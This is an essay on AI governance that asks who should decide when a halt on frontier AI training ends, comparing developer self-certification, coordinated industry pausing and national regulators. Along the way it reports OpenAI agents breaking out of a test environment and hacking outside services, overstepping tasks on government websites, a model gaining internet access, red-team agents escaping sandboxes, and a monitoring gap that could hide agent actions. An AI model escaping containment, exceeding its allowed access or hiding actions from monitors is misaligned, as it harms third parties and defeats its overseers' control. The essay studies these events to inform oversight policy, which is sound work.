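# Who should decide when a halt on frontier AI development ends

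## What it means to lift a halt, and who could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of training their successors. In late 2026 a few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. At the frontier, this uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The first stage is called pretraining.

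A halt is a stop on some or all of that training. Those who call for one mostly fear that developers will lose control of a system more capable than its makers, or that someone will use such a system for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A halt may apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold. Restricting who may use a finished model is not a halt, because training can continue.

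Lifting a halt means ending or relaxing it so that training may resume. A halt can also end without being lifted, because a deadline passes, a court strikes down the order, or the parties to an agreement quietly stop obeying it. The deciding body is the person or institution whose approval ends the halt. An exit condition is what somebody must show, or what must happen, before that body may lift the halt.

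In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A separate provision would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Only the pause has an exit condition, but a later Congress could repeal the permanent ban like any other statute.

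### What an exit condition asks for

A date is the simplest exit condition, and it requires no judgement about safety. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something similar, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill depends on events instead. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version would keep the pause in place until the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required rules. Somebody would still have to declare the department fully staffed. A president who nominated nobody to run it, or a Congress that gave it no money, could prolong the pause for years without saying whether training was safe.

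Most advocates of a long halt want it to end only on a finding that development can safely resume. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a halt as a global moratorium that lasts until the field achieves "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of the present course, and they think reaching such confidence could take decades of research. Researchers already disagree about how dangerous the next model will be, and they would presumably disagree about whether the confidence was justified. Nobody can apply the condition until a law or treaty settles whose confidence counts.

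### Four kinds of halt

Unless a rule provides otherwise, whoever had the power to impose a halt can generally lift it. How this works in practice depends on where the halt came from.

A company that stops its own training can start again whenever its chief executive or board decides to, and no outsider has to agree. A public promise constrains the company somewhat, but the company can rewrite it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, Anthropic pledged in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, then loosened the pledge in 2026 so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

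A regulator that orders a halt can ordinarily withdraw or narrow the order, within the limits of the statute that gave it the power. Its political superiors may press it to do so, and a court may set the order aside.

A statutory halt is harder to undo, because only another statute can repeal it. In the United States that takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. A halt with no exit clause is therefore about as hard to lift as it was to enact. Legislatures can avoid this by giving an agency the power to end the halt once stated conditions are met.

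If a treaty imposed the halt, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 would let the parties end it in whatever way its text provides, or at any time if all of them consent. No single state could lift the halt for the rest, but a state might be able to withdraw. If a state that leads in AI development did so, the others might soon see little reason to stay, and the halt would end in practice without anybody having decided that resuming was safe. States also usually carry out treaties through their own laws, which stay in force after the treaty ends, so they may have to repeal those laws as well.

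These kinds of halt can overlap. A company might end its own pause while a regulator's order still binds it, in which case the regulator's decision is the one that matters. There may also be a long gap between lifting a halt and resuming training. Three Berkeley professors, writing in Mint, propose a "hardwired pause", in which states stop the production of chips suited to training and allow only chips that run approved models. They think it could last a decade or more, but they do not say who would end it. Factories would have stopped making training chips by then, so a decision to end the pause would take effect slowly, which could be an advantage if the decision turned out to be wrong.

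### Five jobs inside one decision

"Who decides?" sounds like a question with one answer, but the decision to lift a halt contains at least five pieces of work, and different bodies can do them:

1. Setting the exit conditions, ideally before anyone knows who will benefit from them.
2. Producing the evidence, for example by testing a model or inspecting the security of a data centre.
3. Judging whether the evidence meets the conditions.
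4. Deciding to lift or to hold, which may bring in matters beyond safety, such as the economy or a foreign rival.
5. Reviewing the decision afterwards, with the power to reverse it or send it back.

In self-certification, a company does the first four of these itself and so finds on its own that it is ready to resume. At the other extreme, a parliament might set the conditions, an outside laboratory run the tests, a panel of scientists judge the results and a minister decide, subject to review by the courts. People most often confuse judging with deciding. A scientist can judge that a model has a one in a thousand chance of escaping its developer's control, but whether that risk is acceptable is not a scientific question.

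An episode from June 2026 shows how the jobs of supplying evidence, judging it and making the decision can be split between parties, although it concerned access to finished models rather than training. The US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The order barred all use by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company switched the models off for its customers, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The evidence came from a third party, identified by CNN as Amazon, that had found a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The department both judged the evidence and made the decision. It first let selected organisations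 use Mythos 5, then withdrew all the controls on June 30.

The conditions for ending the controls are harder to make out. In his letter withdrawing them, the Commerce Secretary listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, including looking for security risks in the models and working with the government on the release of future ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department had those terms in mind on June 12 or arrived at them by bargaining. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that the restrictions ended "through informal negotiations". They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this way of regulating less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. It is also harder to review, because courts and congressional committees need written reasons, and private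 bargains produce few.

### The default rule

The default rule determines whether a halt lapses or continues if nobody decides. It can matter more than which body decides.

Suppose a legislature halts all training above some threshold on January 1 and puts a five-member commission, which needs three votes to act, in charge of what follows. One version of the law ends the halt on July 1 unless the commission renews it. Another keeps the halt in place until the commission lifts it. By July one seat is empty and the remaining members are split two against two, so no majority has found that training is safe or that it is dangerous. Companies restart their training runs on July 1 under the first law but not under the second, although the members, votes and evidence are the same.

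The default rule determines which side has to build a majority, and it also affects how people behave before the vote. If the halt lapses by default, a developer that wants to resume gains from delay, so it has some reason to hand over its evidence late or contest every request for data. If the halt continues by default, that developer wants the commission to see good evidence as early as possible, and opponents of resuming gain from delay.

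Calls for a halt often do not specify what lifting it would mean or who could do it. The best known, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months, which sets the earliest date for resuming but not what happens on that date. Anthropic's current delay in pretraining is closer to a halt that stays in place until it is lifted, since the company has said it will wait beyond January if it is not satisfied, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

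### Two ways to be wrong

A deciding body can allow training to resume when it is unsafe (mistaken lifting) or keep it stopped when it is safe (mistaken holding). No procedure removes both risks, and most measures that reduce one increase the other.

Whether to lift a halt depends on how likely it is that resuming is unsafe and how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that resuming is unsafe, *L* the harm from lifting the halt when resuming is unsafe, and *H* the harm from keeping it when resuming is safe. The expected harm is *p* × *L* from lifting the halt and (1 − *p*) × *H* from keeping it, so lifting is better when *p* is below *H* / (*H* + *L*). If lifting the halt by mistake would be four times as harmful as keeping it by mistake, the body should lift it once the probability of danger falls below 20 percent. If it would be 99 times as harmful, the threshold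 is 1 percent.

People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about lifting a halt, because they value *L* and *H* differently. Barnett and Scher include human extinction in *L*, so for them almost any remaining doubt is a reason to keep the halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts great weight on *H*. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects benefits in medicine and science and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The second reason depends on who is bound by the halt. He estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, so a halt that stopped only the Americans would use up that lead within about a year. A treaty that China signed and kept would avoid that loss.

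The formula leaves out time, which gives reasons both to keep a halt and to lift it. A body that keeps the halt for another month can decide again with better information, while a body that lifts it may be unable to reverse the decision if a dangerous model gets loose. But the harm from waiting grows each month and is hard to see, because patients who might have had a drug two years earlier don't know who they are, whereas the victims of a disaster after a mistaken lifting could be counted. A deciding body that fears blame therefore has reason to keep the halt too long, unless the people pressing it to resume are much better organised than the people who would bear the risk.

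### Four yardsticks

Developers, regulators, legislatures and heads of government, scientific panels and international bodies all have some claim to decide. Four yardsticks help in comparing them.

Technical competence is the ability to understand the evidence, including evidence that someone has selected or made to look better than it is. It requires staff who could have run the tests themselves and access to the full results, because even an excellent panel can't assess them if it sees only a summary.

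A decision-maker is legitimate if the people affected have reason to accept its right to decide, even when they dislike the outcome. Legitimacy may come from an election, a law or consent. National bodies all have difficulty meeting this standard because the consequences of frontier AI cross borders. An American president, for example, has a mandate only from American voters, though people in other countries would also live with the result.

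Capture means steering a public decision toward the interests of those it should govern. How well a body resists capture depends on mundane details such as who pays its staff, where they work next, and whether it can get information from anyone except the companies it oversees.

The last yardstick is the ability to settle disagreement. Experts on AI risk disagree widely, and the June episode centered on such a dispute, in which the government treated as serious a weakness that Anthropic called simple. A deciding body needs a way to reach an answer when its members are split, and the losing side has to abide by it. A body may do well on this and badly on competence, since a head of government, for example, can settle a dispute quickly without understanding it.

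### Early December 2026

Companies have begun and ended their own pauses, but no known government order has stopped frontier training. The closest case is the June export controls, which did not restrict training. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access, and by its own account resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's delay continues. The Sanders and Casar bill has not left committee, and Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would let the government block training, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by the British prime minister,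 Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On December 3 officials and signatories set dates for carrying it out, including hiring external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those dates concern audits and internal controls, and none would stop a training run.

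## The developer decides for itself

Every known pause in frontier training that has ended did so because the company that began it chose to resume. Self-certification is therefore already the practice, and anyone who wants someone else to decide has to explain what that decision-maker would have done better in 2026.

### Why the developer might be the right judge

Developers know more about their own systems than anyone else. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its engineers then reviewed the stopped jobs one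 at a time. Some could resume under tighter controls and others needed changes first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026).

An outside body would have had to find out what each job did before ruling on it. It might well have kept everything stopped for simplicity, including the small training runs that OpenAI hoped would show whether a larger one would be safe.

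Developers can also act fast. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted after July, an automated system watches training runs that involve tools and pages staff if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. No regulator could respond that quickly. But this rule is about stopping, where a delay may let a model escape. A slow restart costs money and delays research, so speed is a much better reason to let developers stop without permission than to let them restart without it.

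A company will also pause more readily if it controls when the pause ends, because it can expect a shorter one. Suppose it sees a warning sign, and would lose $5 billion if the danger were real and it carried on. Each week of pausing costs it $100 million. If it controls the restart and expects to resume in two weeks, the pause costs $200 million, which is worth paying if the danger is more than 4 percent likely. If a regulator controls the restart and usually takes six months, the pause costs $2.6 billion, which is worth paying only if the danger is more than 52 percent likely. So when a regulator controls the restart and the likelihood is between those two figures, the company does better to carry on, and perhaps to avoid looking closely at signs that it would have to report.

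These invented numbers illustrate a real incentive. Most of the gap comes from the six-month wait, not from the regulator's control of the restart. A regulator that had to answer within three weeks would bring the 52 percent down to 6 percent. The $5 billion counts only the company's own losses. If an escaped model would do most of its damage to other people, the company will pause too rarely no matter who controls the restart.

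Nobody can check this argument against experience, because no outside body has yet controlled a restart. Some evidence supports the weaker claim that companies will stop without an order. OpenAI did so twice in three months, and says the cost was considerable.

### OpenAI's August restart

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official described the company as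 having "voluntarily informed" the administration. By August 10 OpenAI had said that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It had therefore committed to releasing Astra while it was still building the safeguards that were supposed to justify the release.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18, saying it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it toward whatever scored well. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so the public apparently learned its full extent only after it had ended.

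OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold because it first wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and accept human oversight. Its security requirements for lifting the hold were fairly concrete. OpenAI required stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code, tighter barriers between risky jobs and the internet, and continuous simulated attacks on its own defences. Monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI did not specify a test for alignment or how much evidence would be enough.

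OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 and told the public on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The post gives a good deal of evidence about Astra itself. In tests that OpenAI modelled on the July incident, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

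Those results bear mainly on whether to release Astra, whereas the run that OpenAI restarted was meant to produce later versions. Good behaviour in one model is some reason to trust the methods that trained it, but more reinforcement learning changes a model, sometimes in ways its developer did not want. OpenAI had held the run back because of that possibility. The company did not say in the post what it had learned about alignment from its smaller runs. It may have had excellent evidence, but readers could not check it.

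METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff, with a colleague from Redwood Research, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They published their report on August 26, two days before the restart. They mostly examined what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, and the new safeguards were not their subject. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, which left the decision to restart with the company.

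OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework while the run was on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had a decent reason, having concluded that training and internal testing were themselves dangerous and that the framework needed to cover them better. The changes it described made its practice stricter. But it was setting exit conditions during a halt, when it already knew how much each condition would set it back. If it had loosened them instead, nobody outside the company could have objected in time.

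### The September restart

OpenAI stopped again around September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Shortly before, it had emerged that the company's agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. So although no authority ordered the pause, the company was under some outside pressure when it stopped.

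The new incident came about three weeks after the August restart. It counts against the judgement OpenAI made then, because keeping risky work off the internet was one of the requirements the company had set itself. However, OpenAI contained the incident and had never claimed that any single barrier would hold. The press accounts also don't connect the research model with the run that restarted on August 28. The episode suggests that "the requirements are in place" was a weaker assurance than it sounded, though it doesn't prove that resuming that run was a mistake.

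The evidence for the second restart was better. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environment. They escaped from sandboxes (the sealed spaces where models are supposed to run), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1 after an 11-day pause. The company concluded that it had found no route to the internet in the tests that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

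OpenAI would not have published such unflattering findings if it wanted only to look safe. But "trivially" leaves room for routes that take some effort, and OpenAI's models are getting better at tasks that take effort. How many such routes to accept is a question about risk, not engineering. OpenAI answered it alone, and because it also ran the search for routes, it decided when to stop looking.

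OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, 22 days after training had resumed, too late for public objections to prevent the first three weeks of work. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had found the weaknesses earlier in the year, in a pilot review separate from the restart. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

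### Who inside the company signs

OpenAI did not name the person or committee that approved the August restart, either on August 18 or in *Path to Astra*. It does have internal procedures for such decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on who is responsible for managing risk and another on how the company may amend the framework.

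Under Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

All of these bodies belong to the companies, though a trustee without shares has less to lose from a delay than an executive does. Outsiders would learn a good deal from knowing which body approved a restart. If the leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group's advice against resuming, the public posts would read the same as if everyone had agreed. Before training resumes, a company could publish who approved the restart and any dissent without giving up control of the decision.

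### Anthropic's unfinished delay

Anthropic has delayed pretraining until at least January, so it isn't yet known how the company will handle a restart. The only condition for resuming is that Anthropic itself is satisfied. Usefully, no date forces the company to resume before it is ready, but nobody else can tell whether the condition has been met, or notice if it becomes easier to meet as January approaches.

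Anthropic's record on written conditions is mixed. In 2026 it loosened a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rulebook, by making any pause depend on its lead over competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a cautious company stops while a careless one a few weeks behind carries on, the world may end up with the careless company's model. But the company judges for itself how large its lead is, and it would be least likely to stop when competition was closest, which is also when companies are most likely to cut corners.

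Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He thinks such promises hold because of what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This might well work for practices that help attract staff and cost little, but a long pause is expensive, and the engineers a company wants to impress may prefer an employer that is still training models.

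In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, doubts that good intentions are enough. He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and will be free to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors only because governments require them. Without such a requirement, he thinks the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

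Karpf was writing in September about Amodei's plan for the whole industry. One of his charges, that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, is harder to sustain now that Amodei has asked Congress for a law that would let the government block training. Karpf had already allowed that Amodei favours regulation, but only the kind that suits Anthropic. The argument about motive still holds, and it applies especially to restarts, because a company's principles cost it money during a pause.

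The 2026 record doesn't settle the matter, because a competent and honest company might have needed only 11 days to repair its defences, while a company in a hurry might have allowed itself no more than that. Both would have reported success. To tell them apart, someone outside the company would have to see the evidence before the restart, or a company would have to stay stopped for months while its rivals pulled ahead.

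### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had considered both problems, the rivals and the self-assessment, three years earlier. Their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing* proposed a scheme under which the whole industry would pause if one company discovered dangerous capabilities in a model.

The scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to any already in use and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the investigation. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety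 threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting that threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. They don't specify either threshold, and they expect whoever decides to need discretion.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who watches over the pause and who certifies that it can end.

| Version | Who checks that developers really pause | Who certifies readiness to resume |
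|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public opinion | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through a contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all the developers hire | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett would "strictly prefer" any of the other versions to the voluntary one, because public pressure is weak compared with money and prestige, and because a developer that runs its own tests can, even unintentionally, run them so that its models pass. The voluntary version also creates a conflict between companies, since those that paused only because of another developer's model will want to resume before that developer does.

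A joint decision has its own problems. Competing firms that vote on when each may resume development could break competition law, and a firm that has fallen behind might want the pause to last. Any member could also pay the contractual penalty and resume early.

Alaga and Schuett preferred a mutual auditor, which they thought desirable and realistic. Developers would promise to resume only with the auditor's permission. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could think of only one organisation able to do the job, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. Three years later, METR had a much smaller role at OpenAI, investigating after the fact with no say in the restart. The two had foreseen that developers would hesitate to give one auditor so much power over billions of dollars of revenue.

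OpenAI's 2026 pauses resembled the voluntary version of this scheme, without the coordination. The company stopped, investigated and resumed by itself, and no agreement obliged its rivals to do anything. Alaga and Schuett built their scheme around failed tests, but the models' actual conduct played a large part in both of OpenAI's pauses. A modern version would need to let incidents, as well as test scores, trigger a pause.

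### Shared standards with no one to enforce them

On November 30 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for something closer to a common rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it, and they asked other leading developers to commit to the same.

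They gave the September pause as a reason. Infobae reported that pausing had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company had to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. This is the best argument against letting each company set its own rules, and it comes from a company that had just tried doing so. If every developer must meet the same condition before training a more capable model, the careful ones lose less ground to competitors.

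Altman and Brockman want to define the proposal's thresholds partly by perplexity, which they describe as the closest thing to an IQ for a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct next piece a geometric average probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, and a better model scores lower. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, an idea the article traces to a November 22 essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

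Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute once everybody uses the same test text. Somebody would have to choose that text and keep it secret, since a model that has seen it in training will predict it too well. The measure also suits pretraining better than the work that OpenAI paused in 2026. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay under a perplexity limit while its model grew more dangerous. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and a developer would have to rely mostly on those for reinforcement learning.

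They also concede that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", in a passage that Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes, but they do not say whose. Under a shared standard without an enforcer, a developer no longer sets the exit conditions alone, but it still produces the evidence, judges it and decides whether to resume. Two developers could apply the same standard to similar models and reach opposite conclusions, and the one that interpreted it more generously would gain the advantage that the standard was supposed to remove.

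Elsewhere, OpenAI has been more specific about institutions. Its *Built for broad benefit* supports an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Altman and Brockman write that society, and not only the laboratories, has to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with self-certification, because each restart on the way to AI that exceeds human intelligence partly settles the question, and at present a company makes that decision and tells society afterwards.

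## A national regulator decides

If a national regulator decided when a halt ends, a company would have to show its evidence to an outsider before it resumed training. A regulator is a permanent public agency that applies a statute to an industry, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does to medicines in the United States. No American or European agency clearly has this power over frontier training, so the case for a regulator rests largely on what agencies do in other industries.

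### What an agency would add

The FDA already lifts halts on research. When it finds that a drug trial exposes volunteers to unreasonable risk, it can put the trial on "clinical hold", and the company must generally stop giving them the drug. The FDA has to explain why it imposed the hold. Once the company has responded to every issue in the order, the agency has 30 days to say in writing whether it will lift the hold, and why. If it misses the deadline, the hold stays in place.

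Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to submit what its smaller training runs had shown about alignment before its restart in August, and an official would have had to sign a decision explaining why that was enough. The public might have seen only a redacted version, since a full account of a company's defences would help attackers, but a court or a congressional committee could have demanded the full document.

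A regulator with legal powers can compel a company to hand over records, whereas METR and Redwood Research saw what OpenAI let them see. When the two groups found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, they could not make Anthropic or Google check for the same ones. A regulator could order every developer to check before any of them resumed development.

A regulator also binds developers that are reluctant to follow safety standards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that one developer's failure to follow those standards could endanger the public even if most others complied.

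### Amodei's proposal

Of the proposals from heads of frontier companies, Amodei's five principles of November 2026 come closest to a design for such a regulator. Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies. The government could then block a model's training, internal use or release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

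Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's essay, reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent ones he regards as arbitrary and secretive. Parekh thinks the proposal is close to a licence to train. A statute would still have to settle the details that matter most for lifting a halt: whether the company must apply or the agency must review its own order, how long the agency has to decide, and what happens if it doesn't answer.

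Amodei proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set thresholds and block models, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarizes the plan in detail. CAISI tests AI models and belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed and then withdrew the June export controls. Unless Congress made CAISI independent, a cabinet secretary could overrule its scientists if they advised against resuming development.

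The grounds for blocking a model also determine when the block should end. If the agency may act only against an imminent catastrophe, it has to keep showing that the danger is imminent, and the company may resume if the evidence is unclear. Amodei would go further and block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). Under that rule, the company has to show that its safeguards have caught up, and the halt continues if the evidence is unclear.

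Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei's essay proposes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, says that the only bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Bullock agrees with much of the essay but predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities, so the company's lobbying in the new Congress should test that prediction. Even under the narrower rule, someone would have to judge whether harm was imminent. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic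 risk", and experts could argue for months over whether a risk is "impending".

The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply only to significantly more capable models, probably with exceptions for safety work. The company could continue training with the help of its older models, so the waiting period is not a halt. Unlike a block, it would expire unless the agency extended it, and Amodei would let the agency extend it substantially.

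Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that waits of this length were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects to the power itself. He calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and complains that Amodei says nothing about keeping officials in line, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An unlimited power to extend could turn a 60-day wait into a restraint lasting years. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each extension and by letting every extension expire unless renewed.

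### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest explicit powers over frontier models of any law in the West. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring these requests or refusing access.

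These powers cover access to the European market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission could bar a model from Europe while its developer kept training its successor in Texas. The Commission might argue that a company selling a model in Europe must stop training it further to reduce the risk. Nobody has tested that argument, and it would not apply to a wholly new model.

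The Commission can still learn a good deal about what happens before release. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported its July incident to the AI Office even though the incident occurred in an internal test.

Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction and no procedure for ending one, so a restriction would continue until the Commission withdrew it or a court annulled it. The Act gives the company a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. During talks, the company can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is a negotiated agreement, like the June settlement in Washington, but it ends in a formal decision that the Commission can enforce.

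### What American federal law allows

In a memo, the Institute for Law & AI concludes that existing law does not let the US government track and license frontier training, but it describes several existing powers that could be used for part of this.

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct industry in the interests of national defence. In theory the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order the others to put different work first. Either order would in effect be a halt for the affected companies, and the agency that issued it could withdraw it. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and no president has used the Act's power to allocate materials since the Cold War. The Act is also temporary. Its 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any use now depends on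 a later renewal.

The same Act also has a gentler tool, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The memo suggests that such agreements could cover a pause or a set pace for larger training runs. If the president approved the terms for resuming, the agreement would address the worry that rival firms might break competition law by deciding together when to resume.

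Export controls let the Commerce Department require licenses for sending software and data abroad or disclosing them to foreigners inside the United States. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could disrupt a training run by removing the foreigners who work on it, but a team of Americans could continue the run. Commerce can lift such an order at its own discretion.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar gap. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, he can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. This might stop a foreign investment or a foreign customer's contract, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model on its own chips. The emergency does at least lapse after a year unless the president renews it.

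The AI Futures Project, a research group, is more optimistic in *How to pace the US frontier*. It thinks the government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation", starting with a temporary pause that covers internal models. Companies might comply if a president demanded it, because they depend on the government for contracts, export licences and goodwill, and few would want to be the first to refuse. But the demand would then rest on pressure, and whoever applied the pressure would decide when to relax it.

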